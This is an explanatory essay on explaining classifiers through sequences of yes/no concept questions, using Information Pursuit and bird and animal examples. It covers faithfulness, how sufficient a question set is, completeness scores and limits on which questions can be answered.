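# Explaining a classifier's decision through yes/no concept questions, and how faithfulness depends on the questions available

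## What is an explanation made of yes/no questions?

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a medical report, and gives it one label from a fixed list, often with a probability for every label. The most accurate classifiers for images and text are usually deep neural networks, and inspecting the numbers inside such a network reveals very little about why an input got its label. One kind of explanation is a short list of yes/no questions about the input, with answers that are enough to arrive at the label.

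Bird identification is the usual example. *Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues, 2022) presents a classifier for a public collection of photographs of 200 bird species, annotated with 312 attributes such as belly colour and beak shape. Each attribute becomes one question, such as "Does the bird have a yellow belly?" For a photograph of a great crested flycatcher, the first five answers establish that the bird has a perching shape, an all-purpose beak and a yellow belly, and that neither its throat nor its upperparts are yellow. The classifier then assigns nearly all the probability to four species. The sixth answer rules out the green jay and Scott's oriole, which have black breasts. The seventh separates the flycatcher, which has a buff back, from the tropical kingbird, which has a greyish one. After nine answers the classifier is 99% confident and stops, and those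 nine questions and answers are the explanation. The average was 14.7 questions per photograph.

### The parts

A question, which these papers call a query, is a function that takes an input and returns yes or no. The question set is all the questions an explanation may use (312 in the bird case). Someone has to choose the set before any photograph arrives, and they do it by hand so that the intended reader understands every question.

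The answers come from an answerer, which can be a person, a trained detector or a language model. In *IP-CRR* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a language model answered questions about chest radiology reports. For the birds, no annotations exist at test time, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained an image network to answer all 312 questions. Because the annotations were noisy, they trained it on one answer per species for each question. If more than half of the photographs of a species showed black wings, every photograph of that species counted as showing black wings. They then modelled how the network's answers, including its mistakes, vary with the species, so that the classifier can allow for questions the network often gets wrong.

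The question should be distinguished from the answerer, because a "yes" in an explanation records only what the answerer returned. A skin lesion may not have irregular streaks even if the answer is "yes". *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) compared four question-based methods on one image of a skin lesion. All four correctly diagnosed melanoma, but three relied on at least one wrong answer from the detector. Across five medical datasets, 27.1% of the strongest earlier method's correct diagnoses relied on at least one wrong answer, compared with 9.6% for the method the paper proposes.

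The remaining two terms describe the process. The history is the questions asked so far about one input, with their answers. A strategy is a rule that takes the history and returns either the next question or the instruction to stop. If π stands for the strategy, x for the input and qᵢ(x) for the answer to the i-th question, then

q₁ = π(empty history)

qₖ₊₁ = π(q₁, q₁(x), …, qₖ, qₖ(x)).

When π returns "stop", the history is the explanation, and the classifier outputs the most probable label given that history. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a strategy called Information Pursuit, which always chooses the question expected to be most informative about the label, given the history. The definitions apply unchanged to other types of input; *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) uses nearly the same ones for text.

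### One branch of a decision tree

A decision tree is a branching diagram with a yes/no question at each fork, one branch for each answer, and a label at the end of every path. A strategy is a decision tree written in different notation. The empty history is the root of the tree, and each longer history is the fork that its answers lead to. Applying a strategy to one input means following one path from the root to a label. Every photograph gets the same first question because there are no answers yet to distinguish one from another. There are at most two possible second questions, one for each answer to the first, and at most four possible third questions.

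The program by Chattopadhyay and colleagues works out only the branch that the current input follows, one question at a time, because the whole tree can be too large to write out. A tree with fifteen questions on every path has 32,768 end points. They also sorted news headlines by topic, asking whether a given word occurs, and this took 199 questions on average. A full tree that deep would not fit in any memory.

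The next question may depend only on the history because a strategy that could see the photograph could encode the species in its choice of question. Access to the photograph could help it pick better questions, but it could also work out the species by some hidden means and then ask question 17 whenever the bird belongs to species 17, question 18 for species 18, and so on. With 312 questions and 200 species, each species could have its own question. Anyone who knew the code could then identify the species from a single question without looking at the answer, so the explanation would be worthless even if the accuracy were excellent.

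This failure can occur in a related family of methods, in which one network selects a few features of the input and a second network predicts the label from them. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani et al., 2021) proves that when labels are free of noise and there are at least as many features as classes, the selecting network can encode the label in its choice of a single feature. The history-only rule prevents this because anyone who has the strategy and the list so far can work out the next question. The choice of question therefore adds no information, and whatever distinguishes this bird from the others has to come from the answers. In the strict form of the rule, stated by Nahiduzzaman and colleagues, the strategy is given neither the image nor the detector's confidence about questions it has not asked yet.

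Asking questions in sequence also makes the explanations what Chattopadhyay and colleagues call prefix-free, meaning that no complete explanation can be the opening part of a longer one. If the answers for two photographs have been the same so far, the strategy either stops for both or continues for both. The first five answers in the flycatcher's nine-answer explanation therefore could not be the complete explanation for some other bird. If they could, a reader who had followed those five answers would not know whether they already settled the species or whether four more might overturn that conclusion. The term comes from coding theory, where it describes codes in which a receiver can always tell that a word has ended.

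### Twenty questions, roads and birds

Explanations made of yes/no questions descend from the parlour game Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it by asking yes/no questions. Geman and Jedynak (1996) adapted the game to computer vision in *An Active Testing Model for Tracking Roads in Satellite Images*. Their questions were small filters that respond to short stretches of road. At each step, the program applied the filter that would remove the most uncertainty about where the road went, given the earlier results. Given a starting point and a direction, it followed highways in southern France for around a hundred kilometres. They called this method active testing, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues, including Geman, now use the same algorithm under the name Information Pursuit. The 1996 method was designed to find the road quickly, and the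 idea that the sequence of tests could serve as an explanation came later.

*Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* (Branson, Wah and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that identifies birds by asking a person questions about them. Most people can't name a flycatcher but can see that its belly is yellow, while a computer can store the traits of 200 species but was, at the time, poor at recognising those traits in photographs. According to Hays's university lecture slides, *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*, the system had 25 questions covering 288 attributes, and users needed an average of 11.11 questions to identify a bird, or 6.43 when the system also analysed the photograph. *The Ignorant Led by the Blind* (Branson, Van Horn and colleagues, 2014) added multiple-choice questions and requests to click on a part of the bird.

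The shorter list is clearly better as a tool for birdwatchers but worse as an explanation, because the system chose its questions and final label partly from its own analysis of the image. The list omits the evidence that made the other four or five questions unnecessary. The later work looks almost the same as this system except for its history-only rule.

### Heat maps and concept bottlenecks

The most common way to explain an image classifier is a heat map, a picture laid over the input. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) defines larger values in the map as meaning that a pixel contributed more to the prediction. A heat map of the flycatcher might highlight the belly, but it would not show whether the belly's colour, shape or texture mattered, or what label the classifier would have given a bird with a different belly. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022)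 distinguishes explanations that yield a prediction of their own, which one can compare with the classifier's, from explanations that only mark or rank parts of the input and do not yield a prediction, at least not directly. A question list with its strategy does yield a prediction.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared Information Pursuit with heat maps on small black-and-white images, using a different sort of question, one that reveals a patch of three by three pixels. For each image, a statistical model of the images guessed the label either from the patches Information Pursuit had picked or from the same number of patches that a heat map scored highest. On handwritten digits, the guesses were right 96.78% of the time with Information Pursuit and 87.98% with DeepSHAP, the better of two standard heat-map methods. On pictures of clothing, DeepSHAP did better, 88.36% to 85.60%. The researchers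 present the comparison as evidence about faithfulness, which seems too generous. The score measures how often the guesses matched the correct label, not how often they matched the output of the network that the heat maps were meant to explain. Information Pursuit had also picked its patches with the help of the same kind of statistical model that did the guessing. The digit results do show that the brightest parts of a heat map can be a rather poor basis for identifying what is in an image.

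Concept bottleneck models are much closer to the sequential method. The tutorial *Foundations of Interpretable AI*, by Chattopadhyay, Sulam and Vidal, illustrates the design with a photograph of a bison. A deep network first predicts a fixed set of named concepts (horns yes, fur yes, wings no, four legs yes). A second, simple stage then computes the label from those predictions, typically as a weighted sum, and the weights are the explanation. The question set and the answerer are the same as in the sequential method, but there is no strategy for choosing questions, so the model evaluates every concept for every image. By contrast, the sequential method's project page, *Information Pursuit*, shows a bison that gets its label after ten questions.

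The tutorial lists three drawbacks of the weighted form. First, adding up weights can't express every rule, for instance that either of two markings points to a disease but both together do not. Second, weights mean little to people who don't work with such models. Third, all inputs in a class share one explanation. The third complaint is a bit unfair, since the predicted concepts still differ from one bison to the next even though the weights are the same. The first is serious, but it applies only to the simple second stage. A designer can replace that stage with a neural network, but that makes the step from concepts to label opaque again.

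### Built to decide, or fitted afterwards

In the bird example, the label comes from the history, with no other classifier behind the questions. But if a hospital already runs a neural network and wants a question list that explains its decisions, someone has to fit the list to the network from outside, for example through a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the network. *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* (2018) makes the same distinction. An explanation made after the fact may be correct near the input in question but plays no part in making the prediction, while other designs predict by applying the explanation.

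Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Their worst case is a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the classifier, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps match those the classifier uses to reach its output. For example, a network might recognise flycatchers by the foliage behind them, while a list of questions identifies them by belly and back. If flycatchers always sat in that foliage,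 the list and the network could agree on every photograph, but the list would still be wrong about how the network works.

A classifier built to decide by questions automatically has behavioural faithfulness, since the explanation and the classifier are the same thing. It also has explanatory faithfulness at the level of the questions, because the listed steps are the ones the program took, in that order, and a reader can watch the probabilities shift after each answer. The list doesn't show how the image network arrived at "yellow belly: yes", which is as obscure as in any other network, or how a further trained network works out how far each answer should move the probabilities. Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that their explanations are guaranteed to be faithful, which is right for the sequence of questions. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting such guarantees without checking,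 with good reason, since researchers once regarded attention weights, the numbers that control how much a language network draws on each word, as inherently interpretable, and later work cast doubt on that. An explanation can also be faithful when some of its answers are wrong, as in the melanoma examples, where the classifier relied on the wrong answers.

A list fitted to an existing network provides a weaker guarantee. Its behavioural faithfulness can be measured as the share of inputs on which the list and the network agree, often called fidelity, and this measurement holds for inputs like the ones tested. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a looser test, based on whether the explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. The choice of test matters, since *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026)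 shows that current criteria can rank the same explanations differently. None of these tests establishes explanatory faithfulness, because inferring matching steps from matching outputs requires assuming that two models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind many tests in the field, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject it outright. When the list and the network label an input differently, the list is wrong about the network's reasoning on that input, but when they agree, someone has to look inside the network to find out whether the reasoning matches.

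## When do the answers determine the classifier's output?

The available questions limit how often any list of answers can match a classifier's output. This limit depends on which inputs the questions can distinguish and how common those inputs are, not on the strategy or the order of the questions.

### Cells

A set of yes/no questions divides the inputs into cells, where two inputs are in the same cell if they have the same answer to every question. A set of n questions produces at most 2ⁿ cells, and usually far fewer, because many combinations of answers never occur (for example, no bird has two beak shapes).

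The answers determine the classifier's output exactly when the output is constant within every cell, that is, when inputs with the same answers always get the same output. A rule that uses only the answers must give every input in a cell the same output, so if the classifier gives two of them different outputs, the rule is wrong about at least one. If the classifier's output is constant within every cell, a rule can look up the output for each cell and never be wrong. Database researchers call this condition a functional dependency. *Strength Is Not Value* (Wan and Han, 2026) defines one as holding when any two records that agree on one group of columns also agree on a further column. Here the questions are the group of columns and the classifier's output is the further column.

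A strategy can't raise the ceiling on faithfulness by asking only some of the questions, because under the history-only rule two photographs in the same cell always get the same history. The flycatcher's history had nine answers, so it covers every photograph that would get those nine answers, whatever its answers to the other 303 questions. Stopping early doesn't reduce faithfulness as long as all the cells consistent with the history have the same output.

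In the answerer's training data, all photographs of a bird species have the same answers. If this were true of every photograph, the 200 species would produce at most 200 different sets of answers. The 312 questions would then determine the species if and only if no two species shared all 312 answers.

### Four animals

Take a classifier that only ever receives four animals, all equally likely, and outputs "bird" or "not a bird".

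| Animal | Flies? | Four-legged? | Furry? | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat | yes | no | yes | not a bird |
| Sparrow | yes | no | no | bird |
| Penguin | no | no | no | bird |
| Dog | no | yes | yes | not a bird |

When a cell contains different outputs, a rule has to commit to one of them for the whole cell. The best choice is the most common output, and the rule is then right for that output's share of the inputs. Picking at random within the cell doesn't help, since the result is an average of the shares and an average can't exceed the largest. Adding up over the cells,

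best agreement = Σ over cells of the largest P(the input is in this cell and gets this output),

where "largest" means the largest value over the possible outputs.

If "flies?" is the only question, the cells are {bat, sparrow} and {penguin, dog}. Each holds one bird and one non-bird, so each contributes 1/4, and the best agreement is 50%. Adding "four-legged?" splits the penguin from the dog but leaves the bat with the sparrow, so the best agreement rises to 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 75%. With "furry?" alone, the cells are {bat, dog} and {sparrow, penguin}. Neither mixes birds and non-birds, so the best agreement is 100%, higher than with the other two questions together.

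Wan and Han describe the same sum as a measure of how nearly a functional dependency holds, since one minus the sum is the smallest share of records that must be deleted to make the dependency exact. With "flies?" and "four-legged?", deleting either the bat or the sparrow makes it exact. In document clustering, the sum is called purity. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* gives an example with 17 documents in three clusters. The most common classes in the clusters cover 5, 4 and 3 documents, so the purity is 12/17, or about 0.71.

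The Stanford page also warns that purity reaches 1 if every document gets its own cluster. This matters a great deal for question sets because ten questions can make 1,024 cells. If the answers were coin tosses, about 91 of 100 test photographs would be alone in their cells. Each of those counts as a match, so the measured agreement would be above 90% even though the questions are useless. Wan and Han use a corrected score that subtracts the one guaranteed match per cell from both the number of matches and the number of records. For "flies?" and "four-legged?", there are three matches among four animals in three cells, so the corrected score is (3 − 3)/(4 − 3) = 0. That seems harsh if the four animals are the whole population, since 75% is then the correct figure, but if they are a sample from a larger population, 75% is weak evidence.

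### When the output is a probability

Some labels remain uncertain even for someone who can see the whole input. A blurred photograph might fit both the flycatcher and the kingbird. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore define sufficiency in terms of probabilities. A question set Q is sufficient for the label if, for every input x and every label y,

p(y | x) = p(y | all inputs x′ with q(x′) = q(x) for every q in Q).

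The left side is the probability of the label given the whole input, and the right side is its probability given only the cell. They are equal when all the inputs in a cell have the same label probabilities. If the input determines the label, those probabilities are all 0 or 1, so the condition is that all the inputs in a cell have the same label.

Sufficiency is stricter than matching labels. Suppose a classifier gives one photograph a 90% chance of being a flycatcher and another photograph with the same answers a 60% chance. The answers may determine the label but not the probabilities. Sufficient answers also need not predict the label accurately. If the label came from a coin toss unrelated to the photograph, even an empty question set would be sufficient, because the photograph would contain no information about the label. The definition concerns the true label, so explaining an existing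 classifier requires replacing the true label with the classifier's output.

Exact equality is rare in practice, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues allow a tolerance ε:

average over inputs of d( p(Y | X), p(Y | answers) ) ≤ ε.

Here X is the input, Y the label, and d a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. In their definition "answers" means the history at which a strategy stops, but a strategy that always asks everything gives the corresponding condition for the whole set. They leave the choice of d open. If d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard choice in information theory, they show that the average equals

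H(Y | answers) − H(Y | X),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the label, measured in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). The difference is the uncertainty that the whole input would remove and the answers do not.

For the four animals, the input determines the output, so H(Y | X) is zero. The answer to "Flies?" leaves one bit of uncertainty about the output, and adding "four-legged?" reduces this to half a bit. The bat and the sparrow, which make up half of the inputs, get the same answers to both questions but different outputs. For the other half, the answers determine the output. The pair of questions therefore satisfies the condition at ε = 0.5 but not at any smaller ε.

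Because ε limits only the average distance, the distance for a particular input can be much larger. A tolerance of 0.05 bits would allow one input in twenty to be a full bit off if all the others were perfect, and in a hospital those inputs might be the patients with a rare disease. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also can't compute the average while their program is working on a single input. To decide when the program should stop asking questions, they start from the stronger requirement that the distance be at most ε for every input, which also keeps the average within ε.

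### A property of the whole set

Whether a question is sufficient depends on what else is in the set. In the four-animal world, "flies?" is uninformative on its own. It becomes informative alongside "four-legged?", where it separates the penguin from the bat and the sparrow, but it adds nothing alongside "furry?". Chattopadhyay and colleagues mention an extreme case in which neither of two questions alone gives any information about the label, but the two answers together determine it.

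This causes trouble for any procedure that checks questions one at a time. In *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, Information Pursuit stops once no remaining question is informative by itself. If that is true at the start, it would stop before asking anything. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' program guards against this by stopping only if the questions stay uninformative for several further steps. *ReCBM* (2026) scores concepts as sets. Its procedure starts from an empty set and repeatedly adds the unused concept that brings the set's performance closest to that of the full list. The researchers then fix the set and evaluate it on separate test data. Measuring the performance of whole sets is right, but a search that adds one concept at a time could still miss a pair that only works together.

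A sufficient question set is also different from a sufficient reason, which *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) defines as a subset of one input's features that, once fixed, keeps the prediction the same whatever values the remaining features take. Among the four animals, the answer "four-legged: yes" determines the output for the dog. But the question "four-legged?" is not a sufficient set, because the bat, the sparrow and the penguin all get a "no" and do not all have the same output.

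The distribution of inputs matters just as much as the companions. Suppose the classifier runs on a garden camera, where 90% of its inputs are sparrows, 8% are dogs, 1% are bats and 1% are penguins. With "flies?" alone, the best rule outputs "bird" for animals that fly and "not a bird" for the rest. It is right for the sparrows and the dogs, so the best agreement is 98%, up from 50% with the same classifier and question. A developer could accurately report 98% for this garden and still know almost nothing about how the classifier handles bats.

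"Furry?" reaches 100% agreement on these four animals, however common each one is. Now suppose the inputs also include a lizard, which has four legs and no fur, and which the classifier correctly labels "not a bird". The lizard gets the same answer to "Furry?" as the sparrow and the penguin, so with five equally likely animals the best agreement falls to 80%. Adding "four-legged?" brings it back to 100%. That question was redundant for the original four animals but is now necessary, even though the classifier treats those four as before. So a claim that a question set is sufficient should come with a description of the inputs it covers.

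### The completeness score

Few real question sets are exactly sufficient, so researchers have tried to measure how close a set comes. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) proposed an early and influential measure, the completeness score, in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. The score was a response to methods that tested each concept's effect on a network's output separately. Such methods may find several concepts mildly related to a prediction but miss the critical one, as Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) later noted in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*.

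Their concepts are directions in the space of values that an intermediate layer of the network can take. The first part of the network processes the input up to that layer. For each concept, the method computes how strongly the layer's values point in the concept's direction, and sets weak scores to zero. A small additional network then tries to rebuild the layer's values from these scores alone, and the rest of the original network computes a label from the rebuilt values. The score is

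completeness = (best accuracy from the concept scores − accuracy of random guessing) / (accuracy of the original network − accuracy of random guessing).

The score is 0 when predictions from the concepts are no more accurate than guessing, and 1 when they are as accurate as the network's. "Best" refers to the best possible rebuilding network, but the researchers trained one with 500 hidden units, so a low score could also mean that training went badly.

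The formula also applies to the four animals if we replace the concept scores with yes/no answers and treat the classifier as correct on all four. The table shows it alongside the two other measures.

| Questions | Cells | Best agreement | Uncertainty left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies? | {bat, sparrow}, {penguin, dog} | 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
| Four-legged? | {dog}, {bat, sparrow, penguin} | 75% | 0.69 bits | 0.5 |
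| Flies? and four-legged? | {bat, sparrow}, {penguin}, {dog} | 75% | 0.5 bits | 0.5 |
| Furry? | {bat, dog}, {sparrow, penguin} | 100% | 0 bits | 1 |

The measures agree at the extremes but differ in between. Adding "flies?" to "four-legged?" removes some uncertainty because the answers now determine the penguin's label, but it doesn't change agreement or completeness because the best guess for the penguin was already "bird". The choice of measure depends on whether the explanation has to reproduce labels or probabilities. *Discovering Reliable Approximate Functional Dependencies* (2017) uses the proportion of uncertainty removed, which would be 0, 0.31, 0.5 and 1 down the table. It also shows that the plain estimate of this proportion from a sample rises even when the variables are unrelated, the same problem as with the ten coin tosses.

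Yeh and colleagues studied a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. They found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97 for this network. If random guessing is right half the time, predictions from the concept scores are about 88.8% accurate. They conclude that the four concepts are highly representative of the classifier.

The score doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it compares accuracies against the true labels and doesn't measure how often the two classifiers agree. Classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 88.8% would agree on only 78.8% of reviews if they had no mistakes in common, and on 98.8% if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible. Also, each of the four concepts gives a number for every stretch of ten words in the review, so together they can carry far more information than four yes/no answers, which make at most 16 cells.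 Even when the score is very high, the concepts may make no sense to people, and Yeh and colleagues point out that the network may then be relying on something that is hard to explain.

More recent work also uses "completeness" in other senses. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a comparison of concept bottleneck models, removes concepts in order of their importance to the correct label and treats a sharp early drop in accuracy as evidence of high "output completeness". Such a drop shows that a model depends on a few of its concepts, but not whether a given list of questions is enough to determine another classifier's output.

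### Bounds from reconstruction

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, measure completeness against the network's own outputs, which avoids the problem with the film reviews. They split the network f into a first part h, which turns the input into a layer of values, and a second part g, the head, which turns those values into the output. An encoder extracts concepts from the layer, and a decoder tries to rebuild the layer from the concepts. The framework then has three errors, each of them a root mean square over a fixed distribution of inputs:

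- The reconstruction error is the distance between the original layer values and the rebuilt ones.
- The fidelity error is the distance between the network's output and the output that the head computes from the rebuilt values.
- The completeness error is the smallest distance from the network's output that any function of the concepts could achieve.

Kůr and colleagues prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

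The left inequality holds because decoding the concepts and then applying the head is itself a function of the concepts, so the best such function does at least as well. The right inequality holds if the head is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that when the layer values move by some distance, the output moves by at most L times that distance. The outputs are also assumed to be numbers (or lists of numbers), the errors to be finite, and the functions to be well-behaved enough for the averages to exist. If the reconstruction is perfect, the other two errors are zero even without the Lipschitz assumption.

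If the concepts are yes/no answers, the function with the smallest completeness error returns the classifier's average output in each cell. That error is zero exactly when the output is constant within every cell, ignoring inputs that have probability zero. Their experiments included a very similar case, in which one of their methods sorted images into clusters so cleanly that each image had, in effect, a single concept. The decoder and head together already returned the average output of each cluster, so no other function could improve on them.

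The experiments used a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts from each of five discovery methods. Every bound necessarily held, but the bound on the fidelity error was loose. The actual error was about a quarter of its limit when the concepts came from the values just before the final layer, and about a tenth when they came from one stage earlier. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affect the output. The gap between fidelity and completeness looked much smaller. Kůr and colleagues trained other functions to predict the output from the concepts, and these reduced the error by at most about 9%. A better function might exist, so this doesn't establish that the gap is small.

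For short lists of yes/no questions, the chain's main difficulty is that a small reconstruction error guarantees completeness, but a large one doesn't rule it out. Suppose the layer holds the three answers about each animal as ones and zeros, the head outputs 1 minus the value for "furry", and "furry?" is the only concept. The concept determines the output perfectly. But a decoder can't recover from it whether the animal flies, or whether a furry one has four legs, so even the best decoder has a reconstruction error of about 0.61. With L = 1, the chain is 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0.61. A good short explanation discards whatever the output doesn't depend on, and the reconstruction error counts all of that as loss.

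The guarantee also covers the full concept values that the encoder produces, which may be long lists of numbers. Kůr and colleagues distinguish these from a concept's activation, a single number between 0 and 1 for how far the concept is present. Rounding the values to "yes" or "no" gives the same answers for some inputs whose full values differed, and the bound no longer applies unless someone fits a new decoder to the rounded answers. Concepts that a user names in advance usually come with no decoder, and Kůr and colleagues say that their guarantees don't apply directly to methods that use such concepts.

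Even when the completeness error is nearly zero, the answers may not determine the label if two classes have similar scores. If a network scores "flycatcher" at 5.1 and "kingbird" at 5.0, an error of 0.2 can reverse their order. A small error means that the concepts contain the information needed to approximate the output, but the best function for doing so may be arbitrarily complicated. A person reading the answers might still have no practical way to work out the output.

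## Which questions can be asked of an input?

Some properties that matter to a decision are missing from the question set, often because nothing available can answer questions about them. Here, a question is "realizable" if some available answerer can answer it from the input with the required accuracy. Research on question-based explanation has no settled definition of the term, and in learning theory it usually means that some rule in the allowed class fits the data perfectly.

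The same question can therefore be realizable in one setting and not in another. A trained detector may answer "Does the bird have a yellow belly?" well from a colour photograph but not from a black-and-white one. If it is 90% accurate, it is good enough for a birdwatching app but not for a museum catalogue that requires 99%. Questions can also become realizable as detectors improve.

When one answer is rare, it is better to set separate minimum accuracies for inputs where the true answer is "yes" and inputs where it is "no". In the headline experiment by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, the questions covered 1,000 words, and a headline with its short description contained 8.6 of them on average. An answerer that always returned "no" would be right 99.1% of the time but useless, because it would never detect a word that was present.

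### Four obstacles

The input may not contain the answer to a question. Two patients with identical chest X-rays may differ in whether they ever smoked, so "Did the patient smoke?" is not a function of the X-ray. As in a cell with mixed outputs, an answerer can do no better than give the more common answer. If 30% of the patients with a given X-ray smoked, it is right at most 70% of the time, however much data it was trained on. Processing can also remove information needed to answer a question. Chattopadhyay and colleagues converted greyscale pictures of clothing to pure black and white, which made shirts harder to tell from pullovers. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on concept bottleneck models, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) point out that when a network condenses an image into a list of numbers, no later stage can recover the information it dropped.

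Even if the input contains the answer to a question, there may be no answerer accurate enough to find it. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compared how hard it is for a model to learn to recognise a scene with how hard it is to learn to recognise the concepts that explain it. For ten randomly chosen kinds of scene, it examined the five concepts with the most weight in the explanation. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to recognise than the scene itself, and for some scenes all five were harder. An explanation that uses such concepts relies on judgements that are less reliable than the one it explains.

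Users may also have no words for the property. A neuron in an image network might respond consistently to a combination of texture and curvature that no language has a name for. A question about that neuron is realizable, because its answer can be read perfectly from the network, but it would mean nothing to someone reading the explanation.

Finally, a question may be too slow or too risky to answer, or it may not be permitted. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report in their tutorial that BLIP-2, a large model that answers questions about images, takes 1.52 seconds per question, while a small network they trained for the same job takes 0.04 seconds. Answering all 312 bird questions would therefore take about eight minutes with the large model and twelve seconds with the small one. In medicine, answering a question might require a biopsy, which carries a risk to the patient. A lender may forbid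 any question about an applicant's religion, even when the application letter mentions it.

Only some of these obstacles can make an explanation of an existing classifier unfaithful. A classifier that takes only an X-ray as input can't use the patient's history if the X-ray doesn't contain it. Being unable to ask about the history may make the diagnosis worse, but it can't make the explanation unfaithful. The other obstacles can, because a network may rely on a property that no detector identifies accurately, that has no name, or that the lender has excluded from the explanation.

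### The main kinds of question set

| Question set | Example | Who or what answers | What makes it intelligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image patches | What does this square of 3 × 3 pixels contain? | A program that reads the pixels | Small patches show edges and background |
| Expert attributes | Does the bird have a yellow belly? | A person, or a detector trained on people's annotations | Specialists already use the terms |
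| Word presence | Does "visit" occur in the headline? | A program that searches the text | Readers know the word |
| Single neurons | Is this neuron's activation above 0.5? | The network that contains the neuron | A name that someone gives the neuron afterwards |
| Questions written by a language model | Does the subject have a leash? | A language or vision-language model, or a smaller network trained to imitate one | The question is in ordinary language |

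When questions are about image patches or words, the answers are never wrong, since a program only has to look them up, but what they mean can be hard to interpret. A patch of nine black-or-white pixels has 512 possible contents, so revealing it is like asking nine yes/no questions at once. In one image of a handwritten 6, the first patch revealed was near the centre and showed a vertical stroke, and the program by Chattopadhyay and colleagues leaned towards "1". The second patch, about three pixels lower, showed a horizontal stroke, which left 2, 3, 6 and 8 as candidates. After four patches, the program was more than 90% confident in "6".

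They also tried other patch sizes. Single pixels required 21.1 questions on average, while 4 × 4 patches required only 4.6 but revealed 54.7 pixels in total. The researchers chose 3 × 3 patches, which required an average of 5.2 questions, because one pixel means little to a person and a large patch contains too many features at once. This judgement about readability seems sensible for handwritten digits, but it might not apply to photographs.

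Word questions are easy to read, but their answers give less information than a reader might assume. One headline contained "eat", which pointed to food or wellness. It also contained "citi" (a shortened form that also covers "cities"), "visit", "york" and "bar", which shifted the program towards travel, the correct category. None of these questions distinguishes New York from the Duke of York, or a bar that serves drinks from a bar exam. The questions also ignore word order.

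Expert attributes have clearer meanings, at least to experts. A dermatologist knows what counts as an irregular streak, but the patient may not. Using expert attributes also takes a lot of labor, because people have to annotate many examples to train a detector, and the trained detector can't answer a new question for which nobody has annotated examples.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest using neurons as questions for tasks where good questions are hard to write in advance. They also show that the questions a network learns for itself can be hard to interpret. In a decision tree trained on the bird photographs, the example photographs on the two sides of the first fork gave no clear idea of what the learned function there was testing. A plausible name for a neuron can also be misleading. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" whose activation tracked whether a text was positive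 or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest giving such a neuron a new label, as a reminder that what it responds to probably differs from sentiment in systematic ways.

Language models make questions easy to write. A developer can prompt a model to list the attributes of every class or to extract them from existing documents. The radiology work in the tutorial used language models and medical knowledge to obtain 591,920 facts from 227,827 reports, and each fact can become a question. At ten seconds per fact, one person would need more than 1,600 hours to read them all, so in practice anyone who relies on such a set being readable has to trust the model that wrote it.

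The tutorial's small network learned to answer these questions from the outputs of two other models, without human annotations. For each training image, the language model GPT first classified the question as relevant or irrelevant to the image's class. If it was irrelevant, such as a question about fins for a dog, the answer was "no". If it was relevant, such as a question about a leash, the answer was "yes" with a probability given by CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. CLIP's scores alone were inadequate because no threshold clearly separated "yes" from "no". The trained network is not given the class when it answers. The method is fast, but many of its training answers reflect what is typical of the class rather than what is in the image.

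The number of questions available matters less than the number a reader has to follow. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* found in a human study that people's upper limit was about 32 concepts, while the explanation methods it examined used between 112 and 1,197. A strategy that stops after fifteen questions stays well below this limit even when it chooses from hundreds, but the headline classifier, with 199 questions on average, exceeds it.

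### A tiny part of all yes/no functions

All these sets are small compared with the number of functions that take an input and return yes or no. In the example with the bat, sparrow, penguin and dog, there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions, because a function can return either answer for each animal. "Flies?", "four-legged?" and "furry?" are three of them. Another returns "yes" for the sparrow and dog and "no" for the bat and penguin, which is hard to word as a natural question.

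The number of possible yes/no functions grows extremely fast with the size of the input. Nine black-or-white pixels can form 512 patterns, which gives 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, yes/no functions. An alphabet of 30 characters allows about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ strings of up to 100 characters, so even if every string were a meaningful question, the functions would outnumber the questions by more than two million to one. Almost all of these functions are arbitrary lists of which inputs get a "yes", and Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that the overwhelming majority of such groups of inputs mean nothing to people.

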